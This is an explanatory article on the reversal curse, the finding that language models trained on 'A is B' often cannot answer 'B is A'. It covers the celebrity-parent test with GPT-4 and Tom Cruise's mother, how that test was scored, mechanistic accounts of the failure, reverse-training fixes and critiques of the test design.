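# The celebrity-parent test of the reversal curse in language models

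## How the celebrity-parent test was run and what it found

The celebrity-parent test is an experiment on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It compares how often a model can name a celebrity's parent with how often it can name the celebrity when given only the parent's name. The standard example is the actor Tom Cruise, whose mother was Mary Lee Pfeiffer. In 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, correctly answered "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but failed in a separate conversation on "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?"

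In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran the test on 1,000 celebrities. They reported that GPT-4 named the parent 79% of the time when given the celebrity, but named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent. Most people would regard the two questions as being about the same fact. Researchers still disagree about why GPT-4 so often answered only one of them, and part of the disagreement is about details of the test that the two percentages don't reflect.

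### Facts from training and facts in context

GPT-4 is an autoregressive model, which means it generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, predicting each token from the ones before it. It learns to do this mainly in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, on a very large body of text. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" therefore trains the model to predict "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" from "Tom Cruise's mother is", but not to predict "Tom Cruise" from "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", because his name comes first.

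Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on "A is B" does not produce A when given B if B never comes before A in its training text. They call this failure the reversal curse. Let *d* be a description, such as "the first woman to travel to space", and *n* the name that belongs to it, Valentina Tereshkova. The strong form of their claim is that, after training on sentences in which the name comes first, the probability P(*n* | *d*) that the model assigns to the name given the description is no higher than the probability P(*n*ᵣ | *d*) of a random other name *n*ᵣ.

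The reversal curse applies only to facts that a model has seen in just one order during training, and many facts appear in both. In the discussion under their forum post *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, the researchers pointed out that even a short text of the form "A is B. A is also C" contains both orders, since the second A comes after B.

The relation between parent and child does not quite fit the "A is B" pattern. The Tereshkova example states an identity, which is equally true in reverse. Reversing "parent of" gives "child of", and the two do not match one to one. Cruise has one mother, but she also had daughters. This complicates the scoring of the test.

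These results concern facts that a model has to retrieve from its weights. Berglund and colleagues also tested facts in context, meaning facts in the text that the model is processing. They gave GPT-3 models of four sizes an invented fact in one order, followed by a question that required the other order. One template stated "[name] is [description]" and asked who the person with that description was. The prompt also contained three correct demonstrations of the task. Accuracy was 100% in every case but one: the smallest model, with 350 million parameters, scored 96.67% on facts that gave the description first. Similarly, when a reporter tried the Cruise family questions for The Decoder's *Language models know Tom Cruise's mother, but not her son*, GPT-4 failed on the question about the son and made the connection only later in the same chat. A model far weaker than GPT-4 can therefore reverse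 a fact in its context, so inability to understand the reversal does not explain the 33%.

The researchers came to the question through an earlier project on what language models infer from their training documents when none of the premises are in the prompt. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland, noticed the reversal failure during that work.

### The protocol

Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular people on the film and television database IMDb as of June 2023. For each person, they asked GPT-4 "Who is [name]'s mother?" and "Who is [name]'s father?" These are forward questions, since text about famous people usually names the celebrity before the parent. GPT-4's answers yielded 1,573 celebrity-parent pairs.

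Next they asked GPT-4 the reverse question for each pair, "Name a child of [parent]." Only the same fixed prompt came before each question, so GPT-4 could not copy the answer from its own earlier reply.

The reverse question in the paper's abstract and best-known figure is "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", but the prompt in the appendix uses the wording "Name a child of", which allows any of the parent's children as an answer. The word "son" reveals the person's sex and suggests that there is only one. Typing the famous question into a chat window therefore doesn't reproduce the conditions behind the 33% result. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that results depend on such choices and that a slightly different prompt might have produced higher accuracy. In a note to their forum post, Berglund, Tong and colleagues add that other prompts can sometimes get GPT-4 to answer the Cruise example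 correctly. They expected more reliable failures with less famous people who do not share a surname with their parent, such as the actor Gabriel Macht. One of them later conceded that Cruise was a poor choice of example, after a reader objected that his mother goes by different names.

The fixed prompt was a few-shot prompt, meaning that it contained a few worked examples before the real question. It first described the model as a helpful and terse assistant with knowledge of a wide range of people, and told it to answer "I don't know" if the answer was unknown or not applicable. Three examples followed. The first asked for a child of Barack Obama and gave Malia Obama, the second asked for Elon Musk's mother and gave Maye Musk, and the third asked for Kathy Pratt's mother and gave "I don't know". GPT-4 was therefore explicitly allowed to answer "I don't know" whether the question asked for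 a parent or a child.

For the reverse question, the researchers sampled ten answers at temperature 1 to allow for siblings. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs give essentially the same answer. At 1 it samples from its unmodified probabilities, so ten runs can produce several different names. Suppose a parent has three children and the model is equally likely to name each. A single sample would miss the celebrity two times in three, even though the siblings' names are also correct answers. All ten samples would miss only about 2% of the time.

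This works less well when the model strongly prefers one sibling. Asked to name a child of Joe Jackson, a model might answer "Michael Jackson" ten times out of ten. If the celebrity in the pair were Janet Jackson, those ten true answers would count as a failure. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes* (2025), a study of whether models take back wrong answers, reuses the reverse questions in a rebuilt dataset that includes all the children of each parent, so that naming a sibling need not count as an error. It is not known how many of the original failures were correct answers that named a sibling.

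### What the percentages measure

The 79% is evidently the share of forward questions that produced a pair the researchers could use: 1,573 of 2,000 (two questions about each of 1,000 people), or 78.65%. The researchers do not break down the other 427 or so, which would include the cases where GPT-4 answered "I don't know".

The 33% has a different base, the 1,573 pairs. GPT-4's forward score on those pairs is 100% by construction, as Berglund and colleagues note, because GPT-4 supplied the parents. The comparison on the same pairs is therefore between 100% and 33%. GPT-4 could reverse about 519 of them and could not reverse the other 1,054 or so.

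The Decoder reported that the research team had found 519 facts that the model could reproduce in one direction only. That is inconsistent with the published score, which implies roughly twice as many such facts. The Decoder most likely mistook the number of successes for the number of failures.

A reverse question counted as a success if at least one of the ten samples was right. This is a generous rule. If *p* is the chance that a single sample names the celebrity, the chance that at least one in ten does so is

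1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

With *p* = 5%, a model would pass on about 40% of pairs, and with *p* = 10%, on about 65%. A score of 33% could come from a model with only a 4% chance per sample of giving the right name on every pair. It could equally come from a model that always gets a third of the pairs right and never gets the rest. The score alone does not distinguish between these two cases.

The rule can only raise GPT-4's reverse score above the score from a single attempt, so it cannot have created the gap, and a stricter rule would have widened it.

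Berglund and colleagues also give a second figure for GPT-4's score on the child questions, 28%, in the caption of a bar chart and in the note to their forum post. They do not explain in either place how they scored it, but for GPT-3.5, in the same chart, they used the average over ten samples. If the 28% is also an average of this kind, GPT-4 would have been right in about 85% of samples on the third of pairs where it was right at least once, and in none of the ten samples on the remaining two thirds. That would be much closer to a firm grasp of some reversals and no grasp of the others. But Berglund and colleagues do not confirm this reading, and the 28% may come from another run or another prompt.

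### GPT-3.5 and the Llama-1 models

Berglund and colleagues recognized that GPT-4 might avoid some questions about celebrities' parents even when it could answer them. OpenAI may have fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts) to avoid revealing information about private individuals, and the effect could have extended to the parents of celebrities. They therefore also tested base models from Meta's Llama-1 family, which had been pretrained but not trained further to follow instructions and decline some requests. Because these models lacked that later training, their prompt included six worked examples instead of three.

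Every model tested, including the Llama-1 base models, was much better at naming the parent than at naming the child. The base models are the most useful control in the experiment because they haven't been trained to withhold personal information. The heights of the bars can't be compared directly across the three kinds of model, because the researchers scored each kind differently. For Llama-1, they drew no samples and used the probability that the model assigned to the correct name.

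| Model | Score on a reverse question | What a pair adds if the chance per sample is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (the 33% figure) | Success if any of ten samples is right | About 40% |
| GPT-3.5 | Average over ten samples | 5% |
| Llama-1 | Probability of the correct name | 5% |

The parent and child scores can be compared within GPT-3.5 or within a single Llama-1 model, but comparing GPT-4's 33% with those models' child scores does not show how many times better GPT-4 is at reversing facts. The forward scores, for naming the parent, are not equivalent either. Because the pairs came from GPT-4, it could not by definition get the parent wrong, whereas GPT-3.5 and Llama-1 could.

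### Who decided what was correct

GPT-4 supplied the parents' names. Berglund and colleagues call them the celebrities' "actual parents", but they describe no check of the 1,573 names against an outside source. The closest they come is a remark, in an appendix passage on privacy, that a simple Google search can identify these parents. If GPT-4 invented a plausible mother for some actor, the invented name went into the list, and the reverse question about her had no true answer. Such cases would lower the reverse score even without a reversal curse, and their number is unknown.

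*Examining the Reversal Curse on GPT models*, Gandhi's course project at the University of Pennsylvania, had the same problem. Gandhi used the same list of celebrities and the same style of prompt, and obtained 1,515 pairs from GPT-4, compared with the original 1,573. Gandhi also treated these pairs as the truth, but called this a major limitation and recommended that later work take the pairs from a trusted source. The rerun still supports the basic finding. Gandhi averaged over ten answers instead of counting a question as correct if any one of them was right, and both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were again far worse at naming the child than at naming the parent.

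For the reverse questions, which named the parent and asked for the child, the answer had to be the celebrity in the pair, but Berglund and colleagues do not explain how they compared names. They required an exact match in their experiment with invented people, but for the celebrities they write only that GPT-4 had to answer correctly. The matching rule could matter for people with stage names or several spellings. For example, "Thomas Cruise Mapother IV" is a true answer to the question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but it would be marked wrong if the rule required an exact match with "Tom Cruise".

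Berglund and colleagues write that the test is "not a direct test of the Reversal Curse", because they do not know the precise contents of the models' training data, and they call any conclusions from it "somewhat tentative". The curse applies only where B never came before A in training, and nobody outside the companies that trained the models can establish that for the 1,573 pairs. Berglund and colleagues hypothesize that sentences such as "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" are rarer in the training text than sentences that begin with Cruise. For a direct test, they wrote their own training sentences about fictitious people.

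## The view that models store a fact in one direction only

To explain GPT-4's scores of 79% and 33%, Berglund and colleagues argue that text about Tom Cruise and Mary Lee Pfeiffer mostly names Cruise first, and that training on text in this order teaches a model nothing about how to get from her name to his.

If both claims are true, GPT-4 can answer the reverse question only for parents whose names come before their child's somewhere in its training text. That would include parents who are famous themselves, such as Barack Obama, and exclude many others. It would also explain why the problem was hard to notice, since the most common facts appear on the internet in both orders. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that facts about who a celebrity's parents are will likely be an exception, because they link a common name to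 a rare one.

### From the training sentence to the weights

When a model reaches the word "is" in "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the training procedure computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight so that "Mary" becomes more likely. Berglund and colleagues suggest that this update may slightly alter the model's internal representation of Cruise so that it contains information about his mother. It would make sense to alter the representation of Pfeiffer too, so that it contains information about her son. But they call the update "myopic" because it depends on how well the model predicted Pfeiffer from Cruise, and doesn't take into account that the model might later have to predict Cruise from Pfeiffer.

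The researchers add that this sketch does not rule out symmetric storage. People often vary the order in which they state a fact, so a collection of texts that contains "A is B" is more likely to also contain "B is A". A model could in principle learn that regularity during pretraining and begin to store new facts in both directions.

Neel Nanda, who studies the internal mechanisms of neural networks, gave a more detailed account on Twitter in September 2023. Nanda compares the stored fact to an entry in a lookup table. Models like GPT-4 contain attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, and artificial neurons, which respond to patterns at a single position. In Nanda's account, an early attention head copies "Tom" to the position of "Cruise". A neuron there responds to the two names together and outputs "Mary" as the next token, with "Lee" and "Pfeiffer"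 to follow. Later attention heads carry "Lee" and "Pfeiffer" to the positions where the model uses them.

The reverse question needs a different neuron, one that responds to "Pfeiffer" preceded by "Mary Lee" and outputs "Tom" and then "Cruise". A model recognizes a name mostly in its early layers, through neurons' input weights, and produces a name mostly in its late layers, through their output weights. Training that builds the entry from Cruise to Pfeiffer therefore sends no signal to the parameters that would hold the reverse entry. Nanda presented this as an intuition, without measurements, and could not think of a way to fix the problem.

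For a very small model it is possible to prove something close to Nanda's account. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, do this for a model with one layer, following an earlier proof by Zhu and colleagues. Let *Y*(B, A) be the strength with which token A in the text counts in favour of B as the next token. If the model trains on A followed by B, and *L* is its prediction error (the loss), then

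∂*L*/∂*Y*(B, A) = −*β*(1 − *p*(B)), and ∂*L*/∂*Y*(C, B) = 0 for every token C.

Here *p*(B) is the probability the model assigns to B, and *β* is the share of its attention on A. The derivative on the left is negative, so training keeps raising the entry from A to B. The derivative on the right is zero because B is not yet in the text when the model predicts it, so no entry that starts from B affects the loss. In the simplest case, with a text of two tokens and a table that starts at zero, the probability of B given A approaches 1 as training continues, while the probability of A given B stays at one divided by the vocabulary size.

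### The experiment on invented people

For their direct test, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent names and matching descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of an invented film. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on short sentences that linked each name to its description. The name always came first for 30 people, and the description for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. The training set also included people whose facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible.

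The researchers tested each fact with ten prompts kept out of training, and counted only exact matches. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows.

| Order in training | Prompt in the same order | Prompt in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50.0% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. That also makes the 0.1% less informative than it looks, since the answer there is a description. This difficulty doesn't explain the 0.0%, where the answer is a name, because the model reproduced names almost perfectly when they came second in training.

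If a model had learned the reverse fact but too weakly to produce it, the right name should still be somewhat more likely than a wrong one. The researchers compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set, using four sizes of GPT-3 and three training runs for each. They found no statistically significant difference in any of the 12 runs, and in 11 of them the right name was on average slightly less likely than the random one.

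This is strong evidence that these fine-tuned models don't store a hidden reverse fact, but it is weaker evidence about facts learned in pretraining. For those facts, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that reverse questions are no harder than forward ones in multiple-choice format.

Reversal still failed when Berglund and colleagues enlarged the dataset from about 3,000 examples to 40,000, tried other training settings and repeated the test on a Llama-1 model. They also fine-tuned Llama-1 models on instructions for answering particular questions. The models scored above 80% when the question came before the answer in the instruction, and below 7% when the answer came first.

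### Evidence from pretraining

GPT-4 did not learn about Cruise's mother from fine-tuning on a few thousand short sentences. Two other research groups independently found the same asymmetry under conditions closer to pretraining.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated how much a given training text would affect a model's prediction. In one test, they prompted a model for the first president of the fictional Republic of Astrobia, whom they named Zorald Pfaff. Sentences that gave the office before the name strongly influenced the answer, even when worded quite differently, while sentences that gave the name first had much less influence. That smaller influence stayed the same when the researchers deleted the office from the sentence, so it came from the name alone. Similarly, in a model with 52 billion parameters,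 putting the Mandarin before the English in a training text cut the text's influence on English-to-Mandarin translation by at least a factor of ten.

Grosse and colleagues give an explanation similar to Nanda's: the model represents its input in the lower layers and computes its predictions in the upper ones, so an update to one does not directly change the other. But they caution that their method approximates the effect of small changes around the model's final weights, so it could miss a more general ability that develops during training.

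Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided that limitation by training models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name, followed by six attributes such as birth date, university and employer. The researchers also trained the models on reverse questions about half of the people, so the models could learn what such questions require, and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was close to zero, even when the question listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name, and even when the training data contained five differently worded biographies of each person. Accuracy improved only when the researchers rewrote the biographies to put some attributes before the name, so the questions no longer reversed the training order.

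These results make it unlikely that fine-tuning causes the reversal curse. They do not establish how much of GPT-4's failure on celebrities comes from the curse, because real training text is far less uniform than 100,000 biographies that all begin with a name.

### Reverse training on real celebrities

If a missing training signal causes the failure, supplying it should help. Golovneva and colleagues tested this with reverse training, in which a model trains on texts in both normal and reversed order. The version that worked best on celebrities keeps names intact in some of the reversed text. In a shortened form of their example, "Cruise was born in Syracuse, New York, to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to, Syracuse, New York in born was Cruise". The model still reads from left to right, but the mother's name now comes first, so the model has to predict "Cruise" from text that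 includes her name.

The researchers pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters. An ordinary model trained on 2 trillion tokens, while the reverse-trained models trained on half of that text in both directions, which took the same amount of computation. The models then completed sentences such as "The mother of [celebrity] is" and "The child of [parent] is". A model got credit for a question if any of its permitted tries was right.

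| Training method | Names parent, one try | Names parent, ten tries | Names celebrity, one try | Names celebrity, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 3.9% | 0.9% | 3.9% |
| Reversed, some names kept intact | 0.8% | 3.8% | 3.6% | 10.4% |
| Reversed in random segments | 1.2% | 4.5% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Reversed token by token | 0.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

With ten tries, success at naming the celebrity rose from 3.9% to 10.4%. Reversing single tokens did not help, probably because it scrambles the names.

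The ordinary model, however, showed little or no gap between the two directions. It scored 3.9% in both with ten tries, and 1.6% against 0.9% with one. These models were too small to answer many questions about celebrities and their parents in either direction. The experiment therefore shows that reversed text improves answers to the reverse question, but not that it removes the kind of gap GPT-4 showed, where a model can name a celebrity's parent but can't name the child when given the parent.

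The reverse-trained model named the celebrity for 10.4% of parents but the parent for only 3.8% of celebrities. If the two sets of questions cover the same pairs, it could not name the parent in most of the cases where it named the celebrity. This gap is the reverse of the usual one, as one would expect if a model learns each direction separately.

Fine-tuning gives a clearer result because the researchers control which facts the model learns. Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on text about invented people that always put the name first. The model scored 0% on reverse questions after ordinary training and 99% after training that also reversed random segments of the text.

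Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*, did something similar with real celebrities. They fine-tuned a Llama-1 model with 7 billion parameters on 1,513 celebrity-parent pairs from Berglund and colleagues' data, and varied the order of the names separately from the word for the relation. A model trained on sentences like "[celebrity]'s mother is [parent]" answered "Whose child is [celebrity]?" correctly 92% of the time, even though the question used a different word for the relation. When the question kept the word "mother" but put the parent's name first, as in "[parent] is whose mother?", the model scored 2%. So it could get from "mother" to "child" but not from the second name to the first. Worked examples in the prompt spelling out the step from one relation to the other barely helped.

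Guo and colleagues then used another language model to divide each training sentence into meaningful chunks, such as a whole name, and presented the chunks in their original, reversed or random order. Accuracy on the questions that put the parent first rose to about 95%.

Newer models still show the reversal curse after ordinary fine-tuning. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned several on parent-child pairs from the same source. Qwen-3.5 4B, a recent reasoning model, scored 99% to 100% in the trained direction and 1% to 3% in reverse.

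### One shared fact or two separate entries

A successful remedy might lead the model to store a single fact that it can retrieve in either direction, or to store a second entry for the reverse direction. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked inside models that had learned to reverse facts to see which of these had happened.

Researchers used training methods that hide some of the words in a sentence and make the model recover them. On the invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues' experiment, ordinary training gave a reverse score near 0%. BERT, a model that reads the text on both sides of a hidden word, reached 86.4%. A left-to-right model reached 45.0% when each training sentence followed a partly hidden copy of itself. Both scores fell to 0% when the researchers never hid the name that answers the reverse question, so seeing text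 in both directions was not enough and the models also needed training in predicting that name.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity when answering a forward question and its reverse. The activity should be similar if both questions drew on one shared fact, but it remained very different. They also tested whether a simple classifier could distinguish the change in activity between a fact and its reverse from the change between two different facts. In the left-to-right model, the classifier did no better than chance, even when the other fact was unrelated. In BERT, it mostly failed when the two facts concerned the same person. The researchers conclude that the models probably store a fact and its reverse as two entries. However, the classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated link between the entries remains possible.

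The theory of Jeon and colleagues is consistent with this view, although it mainly concerns masked diffusion models, which reverse facts fairly well. These models generate text by filling in hidden tokens in any order, and they train by recovering hidden tokens from the text on both sides. If training hides "Cruise" in a sentence that ends with "Pfeiffer", the model has to recover "Cruise" from "Pfeiffer". This strengthens *Y*(Cruise, Pfeiffer), the entry that left-to-right training does not change.

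The reverse question puts "Pfeiffer" before the gap instead of after it, so success on it still needs explaining. In the one-layer model, "Pfeiffer" contributes evidence equal to *α* × *Y*(Cruise, Pfeiffer), where *α* is the attention it receives. With the usual way of encoding word order, position changes *α* but not *Y*, so the model can use the same entry whether "Pfeiffer" comes before or after the gap. The entry from Cruise to Pfeiffer is still a separate number. LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, scored 44% to 48% in reverse after Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned it on parent-child pairs in one order.

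Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, present a result that is harder to reconcile with the one-direction view. They prove that a one-layer left-to-right model fails to reverse facts when trained on forward facts alone, but succeeds when also trained on statements that link each name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These statements, which they call an identity bridge, contain no information about who is related to whom.

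The proof relies on a tendency of gradient descent. Among all the weight matrices that fit the training data, it favours one with a small nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values and roughly a measure of its complexity. A simplified example with two names shows why this matters. Put the links out of A in the first column and those out of B in the second, and let *x* be the untrained link from B to A:

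| | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|
| **To A** | 1 | *x* |
| **To B** | 1 | 1 |

The identity statements fix both diagonal entries at 1, and the forward fact fixes the link from A to B at 1. The nuclear norm is then about 2.24 if *x* = 0 and 2 if *x* = 1, so the simplest matrix that fits the data includes the reverse link. Without the identity statements, the diagonal entries can be 0, and the simplest choice for *x* is also 0.

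In practice the effect is fragile. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 randomly matched pairs of parent and child names. Its reverse score rose from 0% to nearly 50%. In a parallel test with husbands and wives, the plain statement about Alice's name did not work at all, and the researchers had to use the form "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". Accuracy was near 100% for one-token names but only 10% for three-token names, which suggests the method would work poorly for a name as long as Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

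Even so, the result contradicts the strongest version of the view, Allen-Zhu and Li's conclusion that left-to-right models cannot perform this kind of search unless the training data already contains the facts in reverse. The model in this experiment read from left to right and never saw a pair in reverse order. The one-direction view describes the effects of ordinary training well, but it is less accurate about the limits of what such models can learn.

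### Whether the failure is one of reasoning

The test does not establish the stronger claim that language models cannot reason. Berglund and colleagues gave that claim some support when they described the reversal curse as a basic failure of logical deduction in training, but they also called this description a simplification. Models learn to predict what people would write rather than what is true, so a model could have made the inference and still not give the answer.

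In the forum discussion where a reader reposted Nanda's thread, one commenter reconstructed the argument behind the stronger claim as saying that people learn relations in both directions and language models do not, so language models must be fundamentally flawed. By this reasoning, training on reversed text would be cheating, because human brains do not learn that way. The commenter objected that nobody knows this about human brains. Another participant guessed that people also learn in one direction, and manage reversals by repeating a new fact to themselves both ways, as when a student of Spanish recites "casa, house, casa, house". People do find it hard to say the alphabet backwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as a complete failure to reverse a fact.

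The better reply is that the same models easily reverse facts given in context. Nanda explains that when "Tom Cruise is the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is in the prompt, the model can find the subject of the sentence and copy it, whoever the subject is. A fact stored in the weights is not a sentence the model can search, but a lookup from one particular name to another. Failing to run that lookup backwards is a retrieval failure, and is little evidence of what the model could infer with the fact in its prompt.

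Allen-Zhu and Li describe a case in which GPT-4 avoids the problem by writing out intermediate steps. When given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it recalled the sentence before with only 0.8% accuracy, against 65.9% for the sentence after. Yet it could find the Bible verse before a given verse by writing down the verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the text for the new number. This works because Bible verses appear online with their numbers both before and after them. To get from Mary Lee Pfeiffer to her son in the same way, a model would need an intermediate clue that it could recall from her name and then use to recall his.

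## The view that the questions and the training text produce the gap

Fine-tuning experiments show that ordinary training can leave a model unable to reverse a fact, but not that this is why GPT-4 failed on two thirds of the pairs in the celebrity-parent test. The test's two questions differ in more than direction, since the forward question names a celebrity and the reverse question usually names a private person about whom people have written little. Critics have argued that such differences, or the way the researchers chose the pairs, could account for much of the gap.

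### Refusals and wording

In the discussion under Berglund and colleagues' forum post, one commenter shared the researchers' worry that privacy training might have lowered GPT-4's scores. Such training would affect the reverse score more than the forward score, because only the reverse question names a private person.

The prompt may have made this worse, because its only example question about an obscure person, Kathy Pratt, had the answer "I don't know". GPT-4 could have learned from that example to answer questions about obscure people the same way.

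Berglund and colleagues respond by pointing to the Llama-1 base models, which show the gap even though they were not trained to refuse. The longer prompt for these models included a question about a child of Karen Lawrence, with the actor Jennifer Lawrence as the answer. This showed the models that they should sometimes name an obscure parent's child, and the gap remained. Refusals can't explain the gap in these models, but they could still explain some of GPT-4's failures. The paper does not report how many of those failures were "I don't know" and how many were wrong names.

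Privacy also can't explain failures on public facts. Another commenter asked ChatGPT what work the physicist Ed Witten won a Fields Medal for in 1990, and it replied that he had never won one. When the commenter asked who won the medal in 1990, the answer included Witten. This is only an anecdote, but Allen-Zhu and Li measured GPT-4's difficulty in giving the sentence before a given one in *Pride and Prejudice*, and privacy can't explain that either.

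Wording also affects the results, as the researchers concede. They used only one wording for the child question, so the true size of the gap is uncertain. One forum commenter usually got GPT-4 to identify Tom Cruise as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son by asking it to list famous people and their mothers if it didn't know the answer. But this prompt replaces the reverse question with a series of forward ones. Once GPT-4 has written that Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, the fact is in context and easy to reverse.

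Rewording that keeps the same order seems to help much less. In the experiment on invented people, none of the ten prompts got the largest GPT-3 model to produce a name that had come first in training.

### Names that vary or belong to several people

The forum participant who objected that Tom Cruise's mother goes by different names thought that most of the other examples work. When a parent's name varies, the reverse question is harder than the forward one. A model can answer "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" with whichever name it knows best, but the reverse question uses one particular name, and text that uses another helps little. The main test partly protects against this because GPT-4 supplied the names, so each question at least used a version that GPT-4 could produce.

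A parent's name may also belong to many people. One commenter compared the task to a database search. A program that looks up "Tom Cruise" can take the most famous person of that name. No Mary Lee Pfeiffer is famous enough for this to work, so the program would have to search the children of everyone with that name for a star. Another commenter pointed out that some mathematical functions are easy to compute but very hard to invert, and that much cryptography is based on them. That comparison is looser, since anyone with a written list of the 1,573 pairs could search it by parent as easily as by celebrity.

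Ambiguity cannot explain the results on invented people, because the researchers intended each description to fit exactly one person. It could still lower GPT-4's score on real parents, because "I don't know" may be a reasonable answer when the parent has a common name.

Shared surnames, by contrast, make the reverse question easier. A model that has learned nothing about Karen Lawrence could still guess that her child is the most famous Lawrence it knows. A shared surname helps less with the forward question, because "Jennifer Lawrence" gives no hint of "Karen". Some of GPT-4's correct answers to the reverse question may therefore be guesses. This would fit Berglund and colleagues' expectation that it fails more reliably when parent and child have different surnames.

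### How the researchers selected the pairs

Berglund and colleagues kept a pair only if GPT-4 had correctly named the celebrity's parent. A filter like this can create a gap where none exists. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, and success on one is independent of success on the other. Given 1,000 pairs, it names the parent in 500, and only those 500 go on the list. It then names the child in 250 of them. Its scores on the list are 100% for naming parents and 50% for naming children, although it is equally good at both.

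The comparison of 79% with 33% avoids this particular problem because the 79% is a share of all the forward questions, not of the selected pairs. For the model in the example, both figures would be 50%.

The published numbers also limit how much the filter could have hidden. GPT-4 reversed about 519 of the 1,573 pairs, and about 427 of the 2,000 forward questions produced no pair. If GPT-4 could have answered the reverse question in every one of those 427 cases, its reverse score over all 2,000 would be

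(519 + 427) / 2,000 ≈ 47%.

If it could have answered none of them, the score would be about 26%. Both scores are far below 79%, so the filter alone cannot have produced the gap. The calculation assumes that GPT-4 named the parents correctly, which the researchers did not check.

GPT-3.5 and the Llama-1 models were not used to select the pairs, and they were also better at naming the parent than the child. This only partly answers the objection, because the list still contained only pairs for which GPT-4 had named the parent. Models trained on similar text tend to get similar facts right, so the parents GPT-4 could name were probably easier than average for Llama-1 to name too. The *Pride and Prejudice* test is less open to this problem, because its sentences came from the book rather than from GPT-4's answers.

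The simplest remedy would be to take verified pairs from an outside source and score both questions on every pair. Another is to run the filter from both ends. Researchers would start with a list of the same celebrities' parents, ask the model to name a child of each, keep the pairs it gets right, and then ask for the parent. Let *F* mean that the model answers the forward question about a pair, and *R* that it answers the reverse question. Then

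P(*R* | *F*) / P(*F* | *R*) = P(*R*) / P(*F*).

P(*R* | *F*) is the reverse score in the original design, and P(*F* | *R*) is the forward score in the mirrored one. Their ratio equals the ratio of the model's reverse and forward success rates on unfiltered pairs, so the effect of the two filters cancels out. The model in the example would score 50% in both designs. GPT-4 scored 33% in the original design, and the limits above imply that it would score at least 55% in the mirrored one.

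A list of famous parents with little-known children would provide a different test. Text about such families probably names the parent first, so the one-direction view predicts that the gap would reverse and models would be better at naming the child than the parent.

### Whether reversing the fact is worth learning

People seldom write about an obscure woman to say whose mother she is. One forum commenter argued more generally that if a flaw appears only when a model is compared with a logical ideal, and does no harm in practice, the ideal may be at fault. If people cared who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, the training text would include the answer and models would learn it, and a model loses nothing by failing if nobody cares. Learning to reverse facts is also complicated, because a model would have to learn which relations can be reversed. For example, "A mothered B" does not imply that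 B mothered A.

Other commenters similarly argued that statements with "is" cannot always be reversed. "The apple is red" does not mean that red is the apple, and "a molecule is H2O" is odd to write even though H2O is a molecule. One added that if "B is A" never appears in the training text, that is some evidence against it.

The researchers replied that a model that takes such considerations into account should still become somewhat more likely to name A when asked about B, which did not happen in the experiment on invented people. Some link from B to A would be useful even for relations that don't reverse, since "A mothered B" makes it more likely that B knows A. They also argued that some facts, such as recent or underrated scientific findings, matter before many people have written about them, and that a model used for research would need them.

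They accepted, however, that two-way links might not be worth learning. Those who argue from usefulness therefore agree that models fail to reverse facts, and dispute only how much this matters. *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* (2023) similarly hypothesizes that the curse is a feature of how neural networks look up knowledge, not a weakness in reasoning.

Not everyone accepts this view. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* still treats the curse as a basic failure of generalization. It proposes that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, represent the same concept inconsistently and mix up the representations of different concepts.

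### Whether people show the same gap

One forum commenter predicted that people would do worse on the reverse question too, because they store information about a celebrity under the celebrity's name. Another predicted the opposite, because people recognize many names they can't recall. Someone might connect Mary Lee Pfeiffer with Cruise on hearing her name but be unable to name her when asked who his mother is. By the same reasoning, "Who was born in Ulm?" might be easier than "Where was Einstein born?", even though sentences that begin with Einstein are more common.

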